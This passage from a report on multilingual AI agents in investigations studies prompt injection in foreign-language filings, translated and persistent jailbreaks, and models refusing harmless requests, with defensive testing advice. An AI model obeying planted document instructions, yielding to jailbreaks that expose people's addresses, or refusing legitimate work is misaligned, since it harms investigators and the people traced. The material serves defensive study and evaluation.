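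The lower starting rate in Bangla may understate the risk, because Muhtadi and Tazwar used machine translation, which may have weakened the attacks. A fluent speaker might write better ones. The filter's results are more worrying for investigators, since a company could buy a filter based on its English scores and get much less protection for documents in other languages.

There is little evidence on whether prompt-injection attacks succeed more often in some languages than in others. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 runs in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. The paper states that these numbers are too small to compare the languages.

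These results don't show that instructions in another language are generally more effective. But the average matters less here than for ordinary errors, because an attacker can try several languages and use whichever works best. In Google's test, translation weakened most attacks but still gave the attacker some that worked better.

None of these studies planted instructions in Malay or Vietnamese, used real company filings, customs forms or procurement notices, or tested the strongest models of late 2026. A scanned form with dense official text may be more or less effective at misleading an agent than a news article. Until someone tests these conditions, an investigator should assume that a Vietnamese filing can contain an instruction the agent will follow, and that an English-language filter may miss it.

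### Tracing each claim to its publisher

The best check on false content is to find out who first published each claim. For every claim that matters, the agent should give the page, the site's owner and the date, and trace copies back to the original. Five sites that repeat one Xinhua report count as one source.

Someone should open the original source. One false story in the NPR test was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed it to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published such a report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Searching the magazine's own site would have been a better check than asking the chatbot more questions.

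A real source may also fail to support the claim. NPR cites research at Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources the summaries cited. Most of these claims lacked a citation rather than being invented.

Public lists help identify state media. Both NPR and Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database of state and public outlets around the world. NPR combined it with lists of Russia-affiliated sites from CheckFirst, Recorded Future and the French government, because a site that hides its owner won't appear in a list of official outlets. A site on none of these lists may still be a fake.

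A claim from a government-linked source can still be true. C4ADS used Chinese government records to find purchases of restricted chips, and a university has little reason to invent a purchase that could cause it trouble. A state newspaper's denial of the same purchase would be much weaker evidence because the government has an interest in denying it. The agent should report who published a claim and what they stood to gain from it, rather than discard everything from a state source.

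### Comparing answers across languages

Asking the same question in English and in the language of the records takes little effort and can reveal a slanted or missing source. The wording should be neutral, with the same names and dates in each version. "Did this company buy the chips?" is safer than "Why did this company buy the chips?", which may lead the agent to accept the purchase as fact. Each version should also be repeated a few times, since Qwen's contradiction about Romania appeared in only two of three rounds.

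If an agent's answers differ between languages or between repeated runs, that is a reason to check the original evidence, but matching answers aren't proof that the agent is right. As Policy Genome notes, a model can give the same wrong answer in every language, and answers in three languages may all depend on one planted page.

Comparing the sources is often more useful than comparing the answers. If the Vietnamese answer relies on a company's press release and the English one on a court record, the investigator knows what to check next. Sometimes the only correction is in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about false stories that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found that source and summarised it.

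### Keeping reading apart from acting

The safest way to handle planted instructions is to limit the harm that an agent reading untrusted documents can do. One process opens the documents but has no permission to send messages, change a watchlist, edit the case file or save anything to memory. It returns only fixed fields, such as a company's name, its registration number and the date of a sale. A second process, which never sees the documents, works with those fields, and a person must approve any action that affects someone outside the team.

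The fields also need limits, so that ordinary software can reject a registration number of the wrong length or a date field that contains a sentence. The passage that supports each entry could contain the planted instruction, so it should go to a human reviewer and not to the second process.

None of the studies above tested this arrangement. Its advantage is that permissions don't depend on language. A process that can't send email can't carry out an instruction to send one, even if the instruction is in Bangla or Vietnamese, while a warning or a filter may work less well in those languages than in English.

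Memory needs the same care, because the assistants often saved false memories when they had no defence. An agent should start each case with an empty memory, or a person should approve every entry before the agent saves it. Otherwise one planted document could influence several later investigations, and their reviewers would never see it.

Even when the reading process is separated from the rest of the agent, it can still leave something out. If a filing contains an instruction to ignore a shareholder and the process follows it, the result will be a correctly formatted list with that name missing. A second model can read the filing independently, but it may follow the same instruction. Before the agent clears a company, it's safer to have a person who reads the filing's language compare the list of owners with the official registry.

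## Whether safeguards hold in other languages

An agent that can connect a company to its directors, and the directors to their relatives and addresses, can also help someone find a person who is hiding. A dishonest employee, or someone using a stolen account, could ask it for the home address of a whistleblower, a witness or an exiled journalist. Defences against planted instructions don't help here, because the harmful request comes from the user. Much depends on whether the model refuses, and a user refused in English can easily ask again in Vietnamese with free translation software.

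Models can also refuse legitimate requests. An investigator may have good reason to ask about smuggling routes or weapons parts, and a model that refuses such questions more often in Chinese than in English hinders that work.

None of the studies below focuses on tracing people through public records. Most test a wide range of harmful requests, of which invasions of privacy are only one kind.

### Single requests

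In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that harmful requests GPT-4 refused in English often worked after translation into a low-resource language. The same year, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine other languages. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of the Kiswahili prompts, according to *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026).

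Marx and Dunaiski tried some of the same prompts on commercial models from 2024 and 2025, in English and four African languages. Single translated requests now mostly failed to get harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

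The fall from 83% probably exaggerates the improvement. Marx and Dunaiski used only the 47 prompts whose machine translations passed a strict check. The 2023 figure may also come from a harder version of the test, in which Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction to each question.

Newer models' safeguards are, on average, slightly weaker in other languages than in English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) draws harmful requests from government rules on AI and covers 335 kinds of risk in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. Twelve of the 14 models scored lower across all four languages than in English alone, by an average of 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher across the four languages than in English.

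The combined score includes the English prompts, which make up a quarter of the total, so it understates the gap. Without them, the average drop is about 0.04, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores roughly 0.49, a drop of 0.16.

The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language. But the developers' filters blocked every request before it reached either model, so the scores don't measure how the models themselves would respond. *AIR-BENCH Live* also didn't check how many harmless requests the filters block. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has no such filter unless it adds one.

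### When the requester keeps trying

A person who wants to misuse an agent is unlikely to stop after one refusal. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success in one language and a 7% chance in another, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 40% in the first language and 52% in the second. A small gap between languages on single requests can therefore matter more when someone keeps trying.

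*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents against an automated adversary that could change its approach after each refusal. The agents faced 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. The score measures how much of each task an agent completed.

In English, persistence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 16% to 32%, Qwen3-Next's from 35% to 73%, and GPT-5.1's from 24% to 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, which started highest, rose only from 46% to 51%.

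Changing the language had no consistent effect on how easily the models could be misused. Talokar and colleagues tested three models in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and compared how likely each new plan of attack was to succeed after earlier ones had failed. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, mainly because it used tools badly in those languages and so failed to do what the adversary wanted.

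None of the three models was clearly weaker or stronger in Chinese than in English, but the ranges are wide. For GPT-5.1, each new plan could be anywhere from 27% less likely to 38% more likely to succeed in Chinese.

Talokar and colleagues also gave the agents harmless versions of the tasks, and the scores were similar in all seven languages. This suggests that lower capability outside English was not hiding weaker safeguards. People who reviewed a sample of the conversations also usually agreed with the model judges that had graded them. These results are the most reassuring evidence for someone who runs an agent in Chinese, because they come from agents with tools rather than a chatbot answering questions.

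Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations, with much worse results. They took 55 conversations from a collection of successful jailbreaks, first ran them as fixed, machine-translated scripts, and then let native speakers reword and adapt them. The table shows the percentage that ended in a harmful answer.

| Language | Fixed script | Conversation led by a person |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73 | 88 |
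| Afrikaans | 69 | 89 |
| Kiswahili | 62 | 63 |
| isiZulu | 49 | 62 |
| isiXhosa | 46 | 58 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language, but their English results make this doubtful. With human testers, success rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, compared with 12 or 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu. The testers seem to have done better largely because they could respond to what the model said. They also tested only three of the seven models, and only one person tested Kiswahili.

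When the scripted conversations were translated into isiXhosa and isiZulu, the models often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. These count as failed jailbreaks even though no safeguard stopped the attempt, which lowers the measured jailbreak rates. This accidental protection will disappear as models get better at these languages.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

Developers can't work out what to fix from a single failure rate. The model may be too willing to help in any language, it may handle a particular language badly, or a particular request may have lost its meaning in translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to distinguish weak students from hard questions.

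The study estimates the chance of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The other symbols mean the following:

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models.
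- τ is any difficulty left over for this request in this language.
- a is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose that a model has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1 and a = 1. The total is 2, so the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. If in Vietnamese δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5, the total falls to 1 and the safe share to 73%. If the whole of τ came from a bad translation, correcting it would bring the safe share back to 82%. The remaining 6 points would be a real weakness in Vietnamese. (These numbers are invented.)

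The calculation needs some fixed points, because a language that is harder overall produces the same results as a set of requests that all happen to be harder in that language. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and assumed that most of the others had a τ close to zero. Simulations suggest that their method of picking the 40 works reasonably well but can fail when half the requests are harder outside English.

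The researchers applied the method to MultiJail, which includes Chinese and Vietnamese but not Malay. They tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings each, 61 combinations in all, and sent each request ten times. The models were mostly small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In 22 of the 61 combinations, the model failed more often in English than in any other language. These included all the Grok and DeepSeek combinations and two of the five Claude combinations. The GPT models usually did worst in Swahili or Javanese. When each model is counted only once, 6 of the 16 did worst in English. The pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts.

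Grok had the largest reversal, giving harmful answers to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali. Removing the replies that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than 1 point, so failure to understand Bengali alone doesn't explain the gap. The cause of the reversal isn't established, but the differences between companies suggest that it comes from how each one trains its models.

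The study's results on requests for personal information are directly relevant to an agent that traces people. Models refused these requests more reliably than any other kind of harmful request, giving safe answers 97.8% of the time across all models and languages. A model that refuses one kind of harm generally refuses others, so its overall safety record is some indication of how it treats privacy. But nine of the 100 largest values of τ came from requests for personal information, so a few of these requests were unusually hard to handle safely in a particular language.

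Models also gave less consistent answers in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing a request and sometimes complying with the same one. A tester who sends each request once could easily record a refusal that the next user wouldn't get.

Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the extreme cases. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked. Some perfectly translated requests still had a large τ. In 12 of 30 such cases, the reviewers thought the concept didn't carry over, as with a US Social Security number. A Malaysian test of privacy safeguards should therefore ask about Malaysian identity cards.

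### Why the results conflict

Safety depends far more on the model than on the language. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the models' safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a range many times larger than the average effect of language. On privacy requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.94 and Mistral Large 0.26. A study that includes several weak models will report alarming failure rates in every language, including English, as Marx and Dunaiski did.

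The kind of attack also matters. Marx and Dunaiski found low attack success rates for single requests and high rates for conversations with some of the same models, so studies of single requests and studies of persistent users can reach different results and both be right. The effect of language is less predictable. Gemini 3 Flash's safeguards were weaker in French, which has plenty of training text, but showed no clear weakness in Telugu, which has far less.

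Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because nearly all these studies use a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and that model may be worse at judging in some languages. The best evidence on this comes from the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), run by government AI institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Malay, Mandarin and Cantonese but not Vietnamese. A model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages then checked its grades.

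| Language | Share of answers on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Malay, Cantonese, Kiswahili | 5% or less each |

The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

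Such mistakes would make safeguards look stronger than they are, and could also create or hide a small gap between languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* used a single, newer judge and reports no human check of its grades. Japanese is one of the benchmark's four languages, so grading errors could explain part of the average difference of 0.03. The large drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to explain that way.

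The human grades are not perfect either. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The right answer can also depend on local law. The Cantonese reviewers worked in Canada, where the copyright on one of the works in the test had expired, so a request meant to be harmful was legal there.

### Chinese, Vietnamese and Malay

Test results don't support the neat ranking that the amount of training text would suggest, with safeguards strongest in Chinese and weakest in Malay.

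*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) provides the most useful figures for individual languages. The paper turns 200 harmful English prompts into many variants in 60 languages, along with harmless requests that use similar wording. Malay isn't among the 60, so Indonesian is the nearest substitute. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones it refused.

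| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 / 4.3 | 0.4 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 4.0 | 0.6 / 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 / 36.3 | 0.0 / 37.3 | 0.1 / 29.8 | 0.0 / 32.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0 / 4.1 | 5.7 / 1.2 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 4.2 / 2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 / 0.7 | 5.0 / 2.3 | 1.9 / 13.6 | 2.1 / 14.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 / 11.7 | 3.0 / 13.1 | 9.1 / 7.9 | 6.9 / 11.5 |
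| Apertus-70B | 5.3 / 15.2 | 9.8 / 5.1 | 14.4 / 7.9 | 8.9 / 9.2 |

Olmo came closest to the expected pattern, answering almost no harmful requests in English, a few in Chinese and 9% in Vietnamese. Testing it only in English would have made it look nearly perfect. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because all the variants come from the same 200 prompts.

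Llama refused fewer than 1% of the harmless requests in English but about 14% in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which could hinder legitimate work. Part of its apparent safety in those languages therefore comes from refusing too much. GPT-OSS-20B answered almost no harmful requests in any of the four languages, but it also refused around a third of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5 best combined refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, though it refused twice as many harmless requests in Chinese as in English.

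The refusal figures are probably too high. Reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The disagreements were often over softened requests that still seemed to have a harmful purpose. Nobody reviewed the Vietnamese or Indonesian items.

Replacing the English names and places with local ones exposed different weaknesses. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed, requests with local details got harmful answers about as often as those with generic ones. But of the harmful tasks that got a harmful answer with at least one kind of detail, only 40% to 45% got one with both. A test that only translates a list of English requests will therefore miss some failures that a local user could find.

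Of these studies, only the joint exercise has results for Malay. In every language, reviewers judged more than 80% of one model's answers acceptable, and more than 60% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 points of those in English. In Malay, as in Mandarin and Cantonese, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. They also mixed Malay with similar languages, which could make answers harder for reviewers to assess.

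In the exercise, privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in some of the other languages. The share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. These gaps are larger than they would be if English were compared with the average of the nine languages instead of the best. Even so, English-speaking organisations shouldn't assume that safeguards work best in English.

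A developer or buyer without a Malay test can make a rough prediction from results in other languages. When Zhang and colleagues predicted one language's results using only data from the others, their method ranked safe answers above unsafe ones 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which requests to test first in Malay, but a few dozen real tests in the language would be more convincing.

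### Stronger safeguards and what they cost

Developers can reduce the gap by training models on refusals in many languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained four small open models on examples of refusing harmful requests and helpfully answering harmless ones, in 44 languages including Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian. They then trained each model further to prefer the better of its own answers. The table shows results before and after both steps, in percent. The first two columns are averages over many languages, and the last is a school mathematics test.

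| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

All four models became safer. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo became much more reluctant to help. All four got worse at mathematics, a serious drawback for an agent that has to add up shipments or ownership shares. The researchers suspect that the training changed the models too aggressively, so a gentler method might have smaller drawbacks.

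The training helped almost as much in languages it didn't include, so a developer may not need a large Malay dataset to improve safeguards in Malay. However, Malay was in neither the training data nor the test.

An organisation that buys an agent usually can't retrain it but can add instructions or a filter. Talokar and colleagues tested three such defences on Qwen3-Next against their persistent adversary. The table shows how much each one reduced the harmful-task score compared with no defence.

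| Defence | English | Chinese | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard filter | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 12% | 12% | 2% |
| A safety instruction to the agent | 39% | 38% | 37% |

The safety instruction worked best and lost almost none of its effect in Telugu, where the filters did little. The instruction lowered the score on harmless tasks by about 6%, while the filters barely affected those tasks. Adding a safety instruction is therefore a sensible first step, but with it, harmful task completion on this model was still more than 60% of its original level.

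An agent that can trace people also needs limits on access. An organisation can restrict searches for private individuals to staff assigned to a case, withhold home addresses unless a supervisor approves, and cap the number of people each user can look up. Like other permissions, these rules work the same way in every language. The organisation should also keep every request in its original wording, including those the agent refused, because someone who asks for the same person's address in four languages is probably looking for one in which the agent will provide it.

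## Testing an agent in the languages of the case

None of the tests described so far follows an agent through a whole investigation in Chinese, Malay or Vietnamese. An organisation that wants to know how an agent will do on its own cases has to run its own test. A careless test can show a large performance gap between English and Vietnamese that comes from bad translation, or miss a real gap because it has too few tasks.

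A sound test has seven steps: choose the tasks, decide which parts will be in the local language, prepare the versions, audit them, run each task several times, grade the answers, and compare the languages task by task.

### Choosing the tasks and the languages

Closed cases are the best source of tasks because people have already established the answers. The tasks should cover the different kinds of work, such as finding a contract, listing an exporter's shipments, or deciding whether two directors are the same person. Some should involve companies that turned out to be innocent, and some should end in "not enough evidence", because otherwise an agent that always finds a culprit would score well. If the organisation has published its findings, the agent may find the report online, so it's safer to use a fixed collection of documents.

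A short trial in English will show which tasks are far too easy or too hard. But it's a mistake to keep only the tasks the agent passed in that trial. Some of those passes were luck, so this selection would make the agent look better in English even if it's equally good in both languages.

An English-speaking team will usually write its request in English, use English tools and leave the records in their original language. The team can compare this setup with one that has the same request and tools but uses records translated into English. If analysts in Kuala Lumpur will also use the agent in Malay, a third version can change only the language of the request.

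Starting from real Vietnamese records makes the test more realistic, but errors in translating them into English lower the English score and can hide a gap between the two languages. If testers instead translate English tasks into Vietnamese, their errors usually lower the Vietnamese score and exaggerate the gap.

Testers can avoid translation by writing separate tasks in each language, as Aji and colleagues did, but then they have no matching tasks to compare across languages. An organisation that only wants to know whether the agent is good enough in Vietnamese doesn't need an English score for comparison.

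### How a test can create a false gap

GAIA is an English benchmark of research questions with short answers. A machine translation turned one answer, CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub, so an agent that gave the correct code would have failed. It is also a mistake to leave an answer in English when it should be translated. German chess notation uses T for a rook (*Turm*), so a German answer of "Td5" fails if the answer key still has the English "Rd5".

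Kim and colleagues, who work for the translation company LILT, found such faults in the version of GAIA that Hofman and colleagues had translated for MAPS. Linguists reviewed all 165 tasks in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese and changed 81% to 100% of them, depending on the language. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved, averaged over the five languages.

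| Agent | English | Other languages, before repair | Other languages, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7 | 38.9 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 41.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4 | 38.8 | 60.0 |

The repairs removed about half of Claude's gap and 70% of GPT-5.4's. Some of the improvement may come from easier tasks rather than better translations, because the linguists also replaced American details with local ones, such as US highways with Korean roads. They tried to keep the difficulty the same but didn't run an agent to check. A large gap remained in some languages, including Arabic, where Claude solved 49% of the repaired tasks.

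The most important repairs were to mismatched questions and answers. Gemini's result changed on 68% of the tasks with this fault, compared with 41% for awkward wording. Many tasks had several faults, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each. Still, a reviewer with little time should check the answer key before the style. In an investigation, the key should accept a company's name in Chinese characters and in any usual Latin spelling.

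### Finding the cause of a gap

Caciolai and colleagues estimated how much of Claude Opus 4.7's gap between English and other languages on OmnilingualGAIA2, their set of phone tasks, was caused by the model itself. They removed crashed runs and had AI agents compare failed runs in other languages with successful English runs of the same tasks. They sorted the causes of failure separately for tasks that Claude never solved in the other language and tasks that it solved in only some runs.

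| Cause | Never solved | Solved in some runs | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model failure | 33% | 75% | 55% |
| Translation fault | 59% | 12% | 35% |
| Grading fault | 8% | 13% | 10% |

Translation faults are the main cause of failure in the tasks that Claude never solved, because a bad translation is present in every run. One task asked for calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". The Mandarin version used a word for a job title (职位), so Claude filtered by job title, found nothing and failed all three times. Claude's own mistakes are less regular, since it may skip a step in one run and complete it in the next.

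If Caciolai and colleagues had examined only complete failures, meaning tasks that Claude passed in all three English runs and failed in all three runs in the other language, they would have blamed translation for about 55% of the gap and the model for 33%. To avoid this, they also examined tasks that Claude sometimes solved in the other language, and weighted each group by its number of failed runs. The published figures imply that about 48% of the failed runs were on tasks that Claude never solved in that language. Translation accounts for 59% of the gap in that group and 12% in the other, so its share of the whole gap is 0.48 × 59% + 0.52 × 12%, or about 35%. A team that investigates its own results should likewise sample failed runs at random rather than examine only the most striking ones.

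Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that translation faults made only 6.4% of the task-language combinations unsolvable. This is compatible with the 35%, because even a few tasks that always fail add a lot to the gap. The 6.4% also excludes translations that made a task harder but not impossible.

The split between causes is somewhat uncertain. Grading faults probably account for more than 10%, because the analysis counts harmless corrections, such as the recreated calendar event, as model failures, although the fault lies mostly in the grading. Human reviewers confirmed 128 of 140 labels, but they saw each label before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

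The estimates for individual languages are too rough to use, since each is based on about 15 tasks. In Mandarin, for example, model failure accounted for an estimated 46% of the gap, with a range from 29% to 64%.

### Preparing and auditing the two versions

Translating each document separately is risky because an agent has to connect them. If a product has one name in the request and another in the database, a correct search finds nothing. Kuang and colleagues developed a method called BabelFlow to prevent this when they built BabelArena. It sorts every piece of text into three groups:

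- identifiers, tool names and dates, which stay unchanged
- shared names, such as products and cities, which get one translation for use everywhere
- ordinary prose, which the translator can word freely.

Three AI models then carry out the same actions in both versions and look for differences, and people review what they find.

Kuang and colleagues tried this on 40 tasks they adapted into Chinese. The table shows the number of tasks with each fault and the tokens used compared with the simplest method.

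| Method | Broken references | Different behaviour | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text translated separately | 8 (20%) | 2 (5%) | 1.0× |
| Shared names translated once | 3 (7.5%) | 1 (2.5%) | 1.8× |
| Full BabelFlow | 1 (2.5%) | 0 | 3.4× |

Most of the improvement came from translating shared names only once, which also takes less work than the full method. The full method left two fewer broken tasks out of 40 than this change alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Its results in Malay and Vietnamese are less certain because only a model scored the quality of those translations, and that model was one of the three that had already checked them.

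Tasks that test name matching should use the spellings that appear on real passports, invoices and company websites. Giving every name a single translation would remove the difficulty the test is meant to measure.

Reviewers rarely have time to read everything, so they need a rule for judging a translation from a sample. Nguyen and colleagues used acceptance sampling, a method from factory quality control. They set the limit at 5%: a translation should fail if at least one in twenty of its pieces of text has a serious fault, meaning one that could change the correct action or result. With X as the number of serious faults in a random sample, the most that the sample may contain is the largest number c for which:

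P(X ≤ c) ≤ 0.05, if 5% of all the texts have a serious fault

The Vietnamese version had 1,288 different texts. If 5% of them (about 65) had serious faults, a random sample of 167 would contain about eight faulty texts on average, and the chance of it containing three or fewer would be under 5%, so the limit was three. Native speakers checked 167 texts and found one serious fault and 24 minor ones, so the translation passed. The Chinese version also passed, with one serious fault in 200 texts and a limit of five.

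The calculation assumes that reviewers pick the texts at random, but only about 90 in each language were a random sample. Testers chose some of the others to cover more of the material. For 90 texts, the formula allows one serious fault, and none of the five languages had more than one in its random sample.

The same fault can be minor in one test and serious in another. Two Vietnamese airline tasks used *đại lý* for "agent", a word that usually refers to a travel agency or a dealer. The reviewers considered this minor because the instructions still made sense. In a case about who distributes a company's chips, the same word could change the finding.

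Reading a sample also isn't enough to find inconsistent names, because each translation can be correct by itself. Software that compared the retail orders with the product catalogue found different names for the same product in 820 of 2,978 Vietnamese order items (28%) and 21% of the Chinese ones. Nguyen and colleagues corrected the names in a later version, but their published scores come from the earlier one. Some of the drop they measured in the translated retail tasks may therefore come from errors in the test. It's best to have software compare every name, number and date across all the files, and to have native speakers check the meaning of a sample.

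### Running and grading

Each version should run at least three times, with the same model, settings and search tool. If the agent uses the live web, the English and Vietnamese runs should happen on the same days, because pages and search results change.

The team should record crashes separately from wrong answers and repeat the crashed runs. In OmnilingualGAIA2, 8.5% of runs failed for technical reasons, and a single server problem could ruin most of the runs for one language on one kind of task. Counting these crashes as wrong answers would have created false differences between languages.

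Ordinary software can grade registration numbers, dates, amounts and lists of shareholders. Explanations and summaries need a person or a model judge. Model judges are common in published research, but few studies examine their use in languages other than English. In their survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues (2026) found 650 papers on model judges, but only 33 dealt with several languages or with low-resource ones. Many of those 33 relied on a single judge.

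The percentage of answers on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading. If people accept 90 of 100 answers and the judge accepts all 100, they agree on 90%, but the judge has missed every mistake. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about this kind of judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

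In this example, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Caciolai and colleagues' judge did very well on this measure, with a κ of 0.97 in English and Mandarin and 0.89 in Indonesian. But people had graded only the English originals, and the judge graded translations of the same runs. The result therefore shows that translation rarely changed the judge's verdict, but not how well the judge would grade an answer that an agent wrote in Mandarin.

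Other studies differ on how much less reliable LLM judges are outside English. *BabelJudge* (2026) found a 23-point difference in reliability between Hindi and Swahili for a small Qwen model. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), judges ranked models differently for coherence in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Human ratings aren't always a firm standard either, since the Estonian annotators agreed only modestly (κ between 0.32 and 0.39).

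On the other hand, *M-GATE* (2026) found that three judges agreed with three people no less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), annotators confirmed 104 of 117 labels that a judge had given to failed tasks in languages ranging from English to Igbo and Yoruba, but they saw the judge's answer first.

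The amount of text in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do in it. In the government institutes' joint exercise, for example, the judge did much worse in Japanese than in Malay. An organisation has to check its judge in each language, on its own kind of task, by having people grade the answers before they see the judge's verdict.

Two checks take less work than human grading, but neither replaces it. *BabelJudge* deliberately introduces errors into good answers and tests whether the judge detects the errors. An investigator could do the same by deleting a shareholder from a correct Vietnamese answer. The investigator could also give the judge the same answer in several languages and see whether its verdict changes, but as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out, a consistent judge can still be wrong.

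### Correcting a judge's score

A judge can make an agent look less accurate in one language than in another when it isn't. In a hypothetical example, an agent is right 60% of the time in both English and Vietnamese. The judge rejects 95% of wrong answers in both languages, but accepts 95% of right answers in English and only 80% in Vietnamese. The agent then scores 59% in English (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05) and 50% in Vietnamese (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05), a 9-point gap caused entirely by the judge.

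Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how to correct for this. People grade a small set of answers, which shows how often the judge accepts right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects wrong ones (its specificity). Then:

true share right = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Vietnamese, this gives (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60, the correct figure.

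The correction is only as reliable as the human-graded set behind it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small sets make the correction unstable, and that sharing one set between models is risky because the judge may make different mistakes with each. Sharing a set between languages carries the same risk, as the English error rates in the example would give the wrong correction for Vietnamese.

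For a test with a few hundred answers, it's usually better to have people grade them all. Suppose the judge in the example grades 200 Vietnamese answers and, to measure its errors, people grade another 200, of which half are right and half are wrong. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected score a margin of error of about 11 points. If people had graded the 200 test answers instead, the margin would be about 7. Even if the judge graded thousands of answers, the corrected score's margin would stay near 7, because the judge's error rates would still be estimated from only 200 answers. The correction also applies only to the overall score and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it can't fix a comparison of individual tasks.

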